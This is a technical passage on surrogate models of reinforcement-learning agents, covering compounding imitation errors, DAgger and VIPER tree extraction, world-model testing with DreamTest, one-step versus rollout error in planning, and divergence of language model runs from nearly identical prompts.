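One of Qian and colleagues' trees for LunarLander first checks whether the craft's vertical velocity is at most −0.05. If the craft is descending at 0.58 and hardly rotating, two more checks lead to the action "fire the main engine". These rules are easy to follow, but the printed tree stops after three checks. Qian and colleagues tested the full tree, so their scores don't apply to the printed version.

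### What happens after the first mistake

The recipe trains the tree only on states that the agent visits. When the tree chooses the actions itself, its first wrong action may lead to a state the agent never reaches, where the tree has no training examples and is likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run.

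The argument is short. Let a run last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let e be the share of the agent's states in which the copy picks a different action. Along the agent's path we expect eT disagreements, so the chance that the copy leaves the path at all is at most eT. If it leaves, the worst that can happen is that it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

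eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.001, this bound allows an extra cost of 10 in a run of 100 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps it allows 1,000, which is the cost of getting every step wrong.

This is a worst case, but it does occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

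T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

The formula fits a copy that must track whether a switch is on or off. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. With e = 0.01, the copy gives on average about 0.5 wrong answers in 10 steps and about 29 in 100 steps. A teacher-forced test of the same copy would find an average of one wrong answer in 100 steps.

### Labelling the states that the copy reaches

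The loss grows more slowly if the copy is accurate on the states that it reaches by itself. Let c be the copy's rate of disagreement with the agent on those states. Now imagine a series of runs in which the copy controls the first t steps and the agent controls the rest. At t = 0 this is the agent's own run, and at t = T it is the copy's free run. Neighbouring runs in the series differ in a single decision, made in a state that the copy reached. If the copy and the agent agree there, nothing changes. If they disagree, the agent takes over straight afterwards, and the extra cost is at most some number u. Adding up the T differences gives an expected extra cost of at most

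u × c × T.

The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the agent then recovers as well as it can. If the agent recovers within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can end the game, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

If a run is scored only by its number of disagreements, u is 1 and the expected number in a free run is exactly cT. When the agent is available, this number is easy to estimate by running the surrogate, giving the agent each state the surrogate reaches, and counting the mismatches. However, a surrogate can agree with the agent in every state it now visits and still be far from where the agent would have been, which this test doesn't detect.

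The difficulty in training is that nobody knows which states a copy will reach until it exists. Ross and colleagues solve this by working in rounds, with an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Let the copy run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label those states with the actions that the agent would have taken.
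4. Add them to all the earlier data, fit a new copy, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the user keeps the copy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T, at least one copy has a c close to the lowest error that any copy of its type could achieve on the pooled states. This guarantee is of little use if no small tree fits those states well. The proof also requires a convex training loss (one with a single valley), which decision trees don't have, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for trees but has no guarantee.

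Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which a person supplied the correct steering. Copies trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, and a copy trained only on its play often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of standing right next to one.

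DAgger helped much less in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. A model trained with the correct previous letter as input got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Most of the model's input was the image and only a small part was its previous guess, so a mistake could do little harm to later guesses.

### Better and worse than quadratic

The quadratic bound treats e as fixed while T grows. But longer runs also supply more labelled states, and under some conditions this cancels the extra loss. Suppose that the agent never acts at random and that one of N candidate trees copies it exactly. We record n runs of the agent and keep a tree that matches it throughout all of them. A tree that would go wrong somewhere in a fraction q of runs passes this test with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most exp(−qn). The chance that any tree so bad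 passes is then at most N × exp(−qn), so with probability 1 − δ the tree we keep satisfies

q ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

With a trillion candidate trees, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, q is at most about 3.2%, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The expected loss is therefore at most about 3.2% of the largest total reward at stake. This bound stays constant as T grows if the reward is a fixed prize for winning, but grows in proportion to T if the agent earns a point per step.

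A readable tree rarely meets the second condition, because people choose such trees for being much simpler than the network. If no candidate copies the agent exactly, e need not shrink as runs get longer, and the quadratic worst case is possible again.

The argument fails for continuous actions, such as pushes of any strength, because a copied push is almost never exactly right, so nearly every run leaves the agent's path at the first step. The distance from that path can then grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, in a system that moves from x to 0.5x plus the push, an agent that starts at zero and never pushes stays at zero. A copy that pushes with strength 0.7x + 0.001 is wrong by only 0.001 at zero, the one state the agent visits. But when the copy runs freely from zero, x becomes 1.2x + 0.001 at each step, and its distance from the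 agent is 0.026 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 30 and about 45 after 50.

The agent never left zero, so its record contains no evidence against this copy. A record that included states around 0.1 would have shown the mismatch, since the copy's error there is 0.071. One remedy is to add noise to the agent's actions during recording, so that the record includes small disturbances and the agent's responses to them.

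### VIPER and the states that matter

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. When a pole is about to fall, the wrong push ends the episode, but when it is upright and still, almost any small push will do. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that accounts for this difference and became a standard way to turn a network into a tree.

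VIPER uses the agent's own estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the agent from then on, and let V(s) be the reward to expect from following the agent throughout. Each state gets the weight

V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a),

which is the most that a single wrong action could lose there. The rounds are those of DAgger, except that before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights.

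An artificial example shows why Bastani and colleagues didn't rely on agreement alone. A corridor of adjustable length has a side door near its left end. The agent walks left and goes through the door for a reward of 300. In a version where the agent makes 99 decisions, a copy that always goes left matches it in 98 of the 99 states, but misses the door and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right matches it in none of them, but reaches another reward at the far end, worth just under 300. VIPER's loss is lower for the copy that goes right. This makes sense if the aim is a good controller, but that copy is useless for predicting where the agent will go. The copy that goes left predicts this correctly until the last step.

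On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) with a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because they concentrate on the critical states. Even 769 nodes is a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind a single action in a deep VIPER tree, but that people can't do the computations themselves.

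The smaller size also reduces faithfulness, because the tree may ignore the agent's choices where they have little effect on the score. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object to VIPER for this reason. They found that its explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time on one battle task in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward when the tree's action probabilities differ from the agent's. They report that this improved both play and agreement with the agent on three StarCraft II tasks, so the two aims don't always conflict.

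### Agreement scores beside returns

Recent work usually reports one-step fidelity alongside the return, which is the total reward the surrogate earns when it runs freely. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports both for agents trained by several standard methods, including DQN and PPO. Its method extends SILVER, a 2025 technique that looks for states on the border between two actions. Qian and Zhao labelled these states with the agent's actions and fitted simple models to them. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the training set had only 36 points.

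The table lists two of their results beside the two LunarLander copies from the later work by Qian and colleagues, who fitted their models to every state the agent visited.

| Game and agent | Copy | Same action as the agent | Return when the copy runs freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably below the agent's |
| RoadRunner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly above the agent's |
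| LunarLander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's |
| LunarLander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's |

The RoadRunner tree chooses a different action from its agent almost half the time, yet scores slightly higher. Either many of the game's actions are interchangeable or the tree has found another way to play. We can't tell which from these two numbers, and the tree would be useful for prediction only if the actions are interchangeable. The 198.4% also calls for some caution, because the DQN agent was one of the weaker LunarLander agents, and a small gain on a low score can be a large percentage.

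Qian and colleagues never trained their copies on states that the copies reached themselves, so their results also show how often this simpler method is good enough. On Ms. Pac-Man, the trees matched the returns of the PPO and DQN agents almost exactly. On RoadRunner, they earned 102.7% and 98.9% of the agents' returns. On LunarLander, where one bad manoeuvre can crash the craft, the trees kept only 81.8% of the return for PPO, 55.0% for a third kind of agent and 45.6% for DQN. This pattern would be expected if u, the return lost to a single mistake, is much higher in LunarLander. But the games differ in many other ways, and nobody measured u.

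Linear regression did far worse. Its return on LunarLander was −258.1% of the PPO agent's, which Qian and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate until the lander crashes. A more basic flaw is that the model treats action numbers as quantities. If the inputs point partly to action 1 (fire the left engine) and partly to action 3 (fire the right engine), it may predict action 2 and fire the main engine.

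An agreement score also depends on which states it is measured on. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) measured agreement on an even grid over all possible states in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They also started the agent and each tree from 400 different states and compared their returns. As the trees got deeper, they agreed with the agent on more of the grid, but the difference in returns increased slightly. An even grid gives full weight to states that neither the agent nor the tree ever visits, so better agreement there may not affect any actual run.

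### The pole when the tree runs alone

Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree had a perfect success rate largely because of how they trained it. While recording the network, they added random noise to its pushes, so the data included near-failures and the network's recoveries from them. They also collected extra data from the unstable first moments of episodes.

Besides the four basic measurements, they gave the tree a fifth number that they call pole urgency:

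urgency = angle + K × (rate of change of the angle),

where K is a constant. A pole that leans to the right but is already swinging back has low urgency. An ordinary tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold, so it would need many questions to express this combination. With urgency as an input, one question is enough, and the tree can stay within seven levels.

Al-Tamari and Kadour first compared the tree and the network on the same recorded states. The tree can apply only a few levels of force, so its pushes form horizontal bands when plotted against the network's, but the bands lie close to the line of perfect agreement. The constant switching between left and right appeared only when the tree ran by itself.

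A made-up example shows how a tiny one-step error can lead to permanent rocking. Suppose that a pole's lean grows from x to 1.1x at each step without a push, and that the network pushes back by 0.6x, which leaves 0.5x. From a lean of 0.01, the network brings the pole almost upright in a few steps. A simple tree does nothing while the lean in either direction is below 0.05, and pushes back by a fixed 0.06 beyond that. On the states that the network visits, the tree's push is wrong by at most 0.006. But when the tree controls the pole, the lean grows until it passes 0.05 at step 17. The tree's push then moves the pole slightly past upright, and the lean starts to grow in the other direction. The pole keeps rocking from side to side without falling.

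A teacher-forced test can't reveal this rocking, because the tree's pushes never move the pole in such a test. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree switches much faster than the example tree, but they also attribute its behaviour to replacing a smooth response with fixed levels.

The study was a master's seminar project that tested only one simulated machine. It plots the one-step agreement but gives no score for it. It also reports a swing of about ±0.5 radians, which can't be right, because an episode ends when the pole passes 0.2095 radians. The pole does rock, but how far is unclear.

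### The same score from different behaviour

Simple tasks make it especially easy for different policies to earn the same score. In their version of pole balancing, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with a single question earned the maximum reward of 200. On MountainCar, Dahlin and colleagues found that trees of depth seven or more matched the network's average return or slightly beat it, and a tree that beats the network must choose different actions in some states.

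A tree can also match the network's average score but fail in rare cases. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network had a perfect score in 50 test games, and its 31-node tree also played perfectly. Because the tree was so simple, they could use a logic program to check every permitted starting position, and they found one from which the tree lost but the network did not. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball.

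Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one rule at the top, then proved that it never loses. The proof covers only the tree, and they say they have no way of knowing whether the network loses from some other position. A proof about a surrogate applies to the agent only to the extent that the two behave alike, and they had just found a case where the tree and the network behaved differently.

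The same gap affects people who read tree-based explanations. Qian and colleagues tested whether people could understand their Ms. Pac-Man tree by asking 50 participants which action the tree would choose. Correct answers showed that participants could read the tree, but didn't show whether they could predict the agent.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to fit a tree to an agent's behaviour. They then gave a language model the tree's questions and answers for one state and had it explain the agent's action in ordinary language. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, they also tested whether this information helped the language model predict the agent's next action. For agents that put exploring first and had a long-term goal, its predictions were right 95% of the time, compared with 60% when it saw examples of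 the agent's states and actions instead. For agents that put rescue first and had a short-term goal, the tree lowered accuracy to 40%, compared with 75% with the examples. Each figure is based on only 20 samples and covers only a single step.

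## A learned simulator that imagines an agent's episodes

The decision trees replaced only the agent, and a simulator still computed the result of each action. Replacing the agent does little to speed up testing when the simulator is the slow part. People who test a driving agent want to find the roads on which it crashes without running it on all of them. They can train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and generate whole episodes with it. If the network also predicts the agent's actions, it is a surrogate for both the agent and its environment.

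In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a surrogate to look for failures in three agents. One parks a car among other cars (Parking), one keeps a simulated human body upright for 300 steps (Humanoid), and one steers around a track using camera images (DonkeyCar). A short list of numbers sets up each episode, such as the target parking space and which other spaces are full. In re-runs, the finished agents failed in 1.4% of setups for Parking, 6.6% for Humanoid and 12.8% for DonkeyCar. Because one simulator run can take tens of seconds, DreamTest scores thousands of setups without the simulator and then runs only the most suspicious ones in it.

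### How DreamTest produces an episode

1. One network turns the setup into a starting internal state.
2. A second network predicts the agent's next action from that state.
3. A third network updates the state, using the action, the setup and a random draw.
4. Further networks predict the observation, the reward, the chance that the episode ends here, and the chance that such an ending is a failure.

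Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The training data come from the log of the agent's training, so they require no extra simulator runs. Xu and colleagues trained DreamTest by teacher forcing on these logs, but it imagines episodes by running freely from the setup. To narrow this gap, they had the option of adding a penalty for wrong predictions several steps ahead. After tuning, they used 12 steps for Humanoid, 5 for DonkeyCar and none for Parking.

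The log was recorded while the agents were still learning, so DreamTest partly models earlier versions of them rather than the finished ones. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged setups with the finished agents, the outcome changed in 2.0% of cases on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on DonkeyCar, though chance may explain some of these changes.

To score a setup, let d_t be the predicted chance that the episode ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and y_t the predicted chance that this ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

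Σ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d_(t−1)) × d_t × y_t.

Suppose an episode has a 10% chance of ending at step 1, a 50% chance of ending at step 2 if it gets there, and otherwise ends at step 3. The three endings have weights of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure predictions at those steps are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18, or about 0.61. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes. Only the order of the scores matters, because extra failures in the training data keep them from being true probabilities.

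### Three measures of fidelity

Xu and colleagues checked whether the imagined episodes had the right actions, the right path and the right length.

| Measure | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: R² | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Path: error after 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Error of the average training path | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Error of persistence | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
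| Length: rank correlation with real episodes | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

R² is a skill score for squared error, with the average action as the baseline. The path errors are in standardised units, where 1 is a quantity's typical variation. DreamTest easily beats persistence, but the average training path, which serves as climatology, is a much harder baseline. Measured by squared error, DreamTest's skill against it is about 0.54 on Parking, 0.18 on Humanoid and 0.16 on DonkeyCar. On Humanoid and DonkeyCar, the predictions have lost most of their useful information about the path by step 30.

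These figures measure the average of several imagined episodes. Averaging lowers squared error, so a single imagined episode probably strays even further.

The low length correlation on Humanoid means little, because 93% of its episodes run to the time limit and so have the same length. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. This pushes the failure scores towards zero but can leave their order unchanged.

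### How the ranking held up

Xu and colleagues measured the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of real failures among the setups checked so far, averaged over the points where a new failure turns up. A random order would score the failure rate, which is 0.014, 0.066 and 0.128. DreamTest scored 0.120, 0.198 and 0.422. The best surrogates that predict pass or fail directly from the setup scored 0.061, 0.177 and 0.304, although DreamTest's lead on Humanoid could be due to chance.

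They then gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted the failures that were not already in the log. With ten copies of DreamTest averaged, the best search found 14.5 new failures on Parking, 21.5 on Humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, respectively. Random testing found fewer than one on Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four on Humanoid.

Each DreamTest figure is the best result from three search methods. On DonkeyCar, ranking a fresh pool of setups gave the 12.2. A genetic algorithm that started from known failures produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log, leaving only 3.8 new ones.

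A surrogate's ranking may stay useful after its imagined path diverges from the real one, but these results support that idea only where the ranking depends on the imagined path. To test this dependence, Xu and colleagues kept the trained network, removed the imagined episodes, and fitted a simple classifier to the network's encoding of the setup. On the original log labels, the ranking score fell from 0.156 to 0.121 on Parking and from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar. Humanoid is poor evidence for the idea, since the score barely changed there (from 0.210 to 0.205), probably because the starting posture largely decides whether the body falls.

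The best evidence comes from DonkeyCar, where after 30 steps the imagined path is barely more accurate than the average path, yet imagining the episode more than doubles the ranking score. One likely reason is that the path error covers everything in the observation, while a crash depends on a few things, such as how far the car is from the middle of the road. The model may predict these better than its total error suggests.

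Shorter imagined episodes also gave worse rankings. Halving their length lowered the DonkeyCar score from 0.393 to 0.293, so the later steps seem to carry information despite their larger errors. But Xu and colleagues trained the failure predictor only on the last state of each episode. A shortened episode ends in a kind of state the predictor wasn't trained on, which may account for some of the drop.

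### Why a ranking can survive a bad forecast

If a simulator underestimates every agent's reward by 50 points, it still ranks the agents correctly. More generally, if its forecasts for two agents are off by e₁ and e₂, the difference between the forecasts is off by e₁ − e₂, so any error they share cancels.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies for a simulated cheetah and 45 for a two-legged walker. They ran every policy for 500 steps in both a world model and the real simulator. The world model ordered about 98% of the cheetah pairs and 90% of the walker pairs correctly. For walker policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference between two policies was about 11% of their two separate errors combined. For the cheetah it was 67%, which means much less of the error cancelled.

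*DriftWorld* (2026) ranked seven policies for a block-pushing task correctly except for one pair. *GroundedDream* (2026) describes two world models that overestimated success, most of all for weak policies. This shrinks the gaps between policies and makes it easier for noise to reverse their order.

Rankings also become less reliable when someone optimises against the model. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task a little further inside the frozen world model, which then put 30% of the cheetah comparisons and 20% of the walker comparisons in the wrong order. The real reward of one cheetah policy fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. DreamTest carries a similar risk, because its search for the highest failure scores will also find setups that the surrogate has scored too high. The count of confirmed failures is trustworthy because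 they are confirmed in the simulator, not the surrogate.

### One-step error and planning

World models also help robots plan. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) examines whether a smaller one-step error leads to better plans, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts the next internal encoding of an image instead of its pixels.

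The researchers took published models for three tasks and trained each for five more epochs (passes through the data), with three random seeds. To express the errors in physical units, they trained a decoder to read positions and angles from the encodings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted encodings. They measured planning success on 50 test cases with three planning seeds.

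On PushT, a task that involves pushing a block into place, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by another 11%, but success rose by only 0.2 points. Across the 15 saved models from epochs 1 to 5, error and success were almost uncorrelated (−0.010). Success also stopped improving in the areas with the least training data, where it was still below 90%, so the plateau was not simply a result of the task being too easy.

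A correlation near zero is weaker evidence here than it looks, because the 15 models cover a narrow range of errors and the success of an unchanged PushT model varied between 84% and 96% from seed to seed. That much noise could easily hide a modest benefit. The result on TwoRoom, a navigation task, is more convincing. One-step error fell by 93%, while planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1).

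Cheung and He point out that they measured error under teacher forcing, while a planner runs the model on its own predictions. They did not measure rollout error, and they say that doing so would settle how far their result generalises. Their study shows that one-step error is a poor guide to planning, but not whether rollout error would be a better one.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, measured rollout error for the same kind of JEPA a month earlier. They compared it with a simpler model in which, for any given action, the next state is a linear function of the current state plus a constant. They trained the simpler model on its own predictions over five steps. Its one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of the standard JEPA, but its planner succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with the JEPA's 82.7%.

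On PushT, the simpler model had a larger rollout error than the standard model for the first four steps and a smaller one after that. Over 20 steps, its error grew 6.3-fold, while the standard model's grew 12.8-fold. This is the same kind of crossover as between copies A and B, but in trained networks. Rollout error doesn't fully explain success rates, though. On a robot-arm task called Cube, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the range, yet one succeeded 94.0% of the time and the other 67.3%.

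Part of the explanation may be that a planner needs the differences between actions to be right. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran many action sequences from the same starting state and split the squared error exactly in two:

total error = error in the average outcome + error in how each outcome differs from the average.

The error in the average was the larger part of the total error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting the differences improved the ranking of actions more than correcting the average did, even though it left a larger total error. In a separate test with another model, correcting the average worked better on two tasks, so neither correction is always better.

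A model with better one-step accuracy can even do worse when goals are far off. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three JEPA models on TwoRoom and reported their one-step error relative to a forecast in which nothing moves.

| One-step error | Nearby goals reached | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

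With distant goals, the two more accurate models tended to overshoot and ended up further from the goal, on average, than random movement did. Singh used only one training run per model, and the least accurate model also worked from one past image instead of three, so accuracy may not be the cause.

### Replaying actions and reacting to the state

Errors grow differently when an agent reacts to what happens than when a planner tests a fixed sequence of actions. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) showed this on the pole-balancing task in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*. They trained small networks on 20,000 steps of random pushing to simulate the cart and pole. They then compared rollouts that replayed a fixed list of pushes with rollouts in which a policy chose each push based on the simulated state.

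With fixed pushes, even the best network could not stay close to the true path for hundreds of steps. With a reacting policy, every network stayed close except one trained for a single epoch. A network trained for ten epochs drifted only slightly, even though its one-step error was much larger than the best network's.

The made-up pole from the previous section shows why. Its lean grows from x to 1.1x at each step without a push, and the controller pushes back by 0.6x. Suppose that the simulator adds an error of 0.001 per step. If we replay the same pushes in the simulator and in reality, they cancel out of the difference d between the two leans, which leaves

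d(t+1) = 1.1 d(t) + 0.001.

The difference is about 0.016 after 10 steps and 1.16 after 50. If the controller reacts to the simulated lean instead, it also pushes back against the error:

d(t+1) = 0.5 d(t) + 0.001.

Now the difference never exceeds 0.002, even though the simulator is exactly as inaccurate as before. So the growth rate in the forecasters' formulas depends on the agent and its surroundings together.

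Fixed actions don't always cause fast drift. In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) replayed fixed actions in a simulated maze. A model that worked from images went wrong within a few steps, but an otherwise identical model that worked from the true position and heading kept its error near zero. Small errors don't grow in a maze as they do with a falling pole, and most of the drift came from how the first model encoded the images.

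Feedback shrinks errors only if the policy steers different states back towards the same place. At a fork in the road, a small error could send the simulated agent left when the real one goes right, and its later reactions would take it further away. Balancing a pole is also an easy test of a simulator, because the simulated and real poles look alike while both are upright, even if the simulator is wrong about how poles fall.

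Wissmann and colleagues used the policy itself in their rollouts, while DreamTest uses a learned copy, so its feedback is only approximately right. Xu and colleagues suggest, for future work, querying the real agent. This would remove errors in imitating the agent's choices, but not errors in predicting its surroundings.

A planner can also correct itself by checking the real outcomes of its actions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that imagined five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes without checking and in 30% when it checked after every action. When it imagined thirty steps ahead, checking raised success from 36% to 52%.

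### Predicting a distant state in one jump

Taking fewer steps can also limit the build-up of errors. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks that take a state s and a number of steps T and directly predict the state T steps later. The networks modeled three physical systems, which were waves in a chemical reaction, fast gas flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing in a box. Each network learned jumps of several lengths, up to 64 steps.

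This gives a cheap way to estimate the error. If f(s, T) is the prediction, one jump of length T should lead to the same place as two jumps of half that length, so the estimate is the distance between the two answers:

estimate = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖.

A large disagreement shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove that either is right. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to agree with themselves, the networks learned to return the starting state unchanged, so their two answers matched almost perfectly but predicted nothing. The estimate is useful only because the main networks also learned from the true future states.

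To test the estimate, they checked how often it was higher for a run from the worst quarter than for a run from the rest, where chance would be 50%. Across 54 combinations of system, jump length and test set, the median was 76%. The lowest was 44%, for a ball whose bounciness and gravity were far outside the training range. Retraining the network also changed the results. For 64-step jumps in the gas flow, the figure was 95% in the main table but averaged 72% over three retrained networks.

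The estimate was still useful for choosing which runs to correct. Lakshmanan and Chopra used an exact solver for the quarter of runs with the highest estimates, which reduced the average error of 64-step jumps by 43% to 52%. Choosing a quarter at random would have reduced it by 25%.

They also chained eight jumps of 64 steps, for 512 steps. Between the first jump and the eighth, the average error grew 2.5-fold for the chemical waves and 1.7-fold for the ball. It stayed roughly flat for the gas flow, but a few runs with shocks had very large errors. Lakshmanan and Chopra say the estimate is large on those runs and remains useful in chains, but for the chains they measured only the true error, not how well the estimate ranked it.

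The estimate may not work as well in a chain of jumps. After the first jump, both answers start from the network's own prediction, so comparing them can reveal a new error but not one carried over from earlier. If the first jump misses a bounce, the two answers could agree perfectly on each of the next seven jumps even though the predicted ball is in the wrong place. A user would at least have to keep the estimates from all the earlier jumps and allow for how fast errors grow.

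None of the three systems contains an agent. A network could learn to jump over 64 steps of an agent's behaviour, but the error estimate would be unreliable if the agent sometimes acts at random. If the agent goes through one of two doors with equal chance, a network trained on squared error would predict a point between them, where the agent never stands. A second jump from that point could end almost anywhere, so the two answers could disagree even if each jump gave exactly the right average for its starting state.

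## Language models started from almost the same input

Lorenz suggested measuring a weather model's sensitivity by running it twice from almost the same start. We can do the same with an agent, without any surrogate. If the runs stay close, a surrogate's small errors may matter little. If they separate, even an excellent surrogate will eventually diverge from the agent's path, though it may still predict the outcome or the statistics.

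A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so a small difference inside it may not change its picks for a while, as with other agents that choose from a list of actions. Each token it picks becomes part of its input for the next one.

### A hidden difference, then a jump

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They prompted it for long answers, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel.

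A language model first turns each token of a prompt into an embedding, which in this model is a list of 1,536 numbers. Jaca and colleagues added a small random disturbance to the embeddings instead of changing the words, so that they could control the size of the change. The disturbances had a total size of 0.00025 to 0.0005. Smaller ones would have been lost in the rounding errors of the model's 16-bit arithmetic, and larger ones could have changed the first token the model generated, which would have been like comparing two unrelated prompts. The model then used greedy decoding, always picking the token with the highest score, so no randomness entered later.

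To measure the separation, they recorded the model's hidden state at each token, which is the list of numbers in the last layer from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Their main measure for two hidden states x and y is the cosine distance,

1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They applied it over a sliding window of 16 tokens, because the hidden state at a single token mostly describes that token rather than the whole text.

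This measure compares the two runs position by position, so one extra word early in one run shifts everything after it, and the distance can be large even if both texts make the same points. Jaca and colleagues therefore used measures that allow for shifts. Dynamic time warping, for example, can match a point in one run with a slightly earlier or later point in the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point in either run and the closest point in the other. They also used a separate network to embed each sentence, then compared the runs by sentence.

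About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs picked the same tokens, and the disturbance was visible only in the hidden states, where it sometimes shrank. Once the runs picked different tokens, they continued from different texts, and the distance rose quickly until it saturated. The sentence embeddings showed a similar pattern, but the rise was more gradual.

An exponential curve fits such a record poorly. Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 0.001 for 200 tokens and then jumps to 0.3 by token 210. An exponential through the first and last points has a rate of 0.027 per token and predicts a distance of 0.015 at token 100, which is 15 times too large. If the same jump happens 200 tokens later, the fitted rate drops to 0.014. The rate depends almost entirely on when the jump happens and doesn't describe steady growth.

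Jaca and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, the time of first divergence, which is the number of tokens generated before the two runs first pick different ones. They use its distribution over many pairs to measure sensitivity, with earlier divergence meaning higher sensitivity. It is also the strictest kind of faithfulness horizon, since it ends at the first token that doesn't match. This makes it easy to measure, but a harmless synonym counts as much as a wrong number.

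### What happens when the model can't see its prompt

A disturbance in the prompt can reach later text only through attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to the most recent tokens and again measured the time of first divergence, using a disturbance of 0.0001.

| Attention window | What the runs did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
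| One token | Never separated | No information passes between tokens |
| Very small | Separated almost at once | Disturbed tokens make up most of what the model sees |
| Medium | Never separated | The first new tokens match, and soon the window contains only matching text |
| Large | Separated, but later | The disturbed prompt stays in view |

"Never" here means not within the length of the test, and the exact pattern depends on the size of the disturbance. The explanation for medium windows also leaves out one way the prompt could still have an influence after it leaves the window. In a model with 28 layers, each token can pass on traces of the tokens just before it, so some of the prompt's influence may remain. If so, it was too weak to change a token.

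The prompt influences the choice of every later token as long as it stays in the model's context window. An error in a weather forecast's starting state, by contrast, enters once and then grows or shrinks. If the prompt leaves the window before any token has changed, the two runs can stay identical. Similarly, if an agent discards its oldest text, an early difference might stop affecting it, provided that everything it has written since matches the other run.

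### Committees that deliberate for 20 rounds

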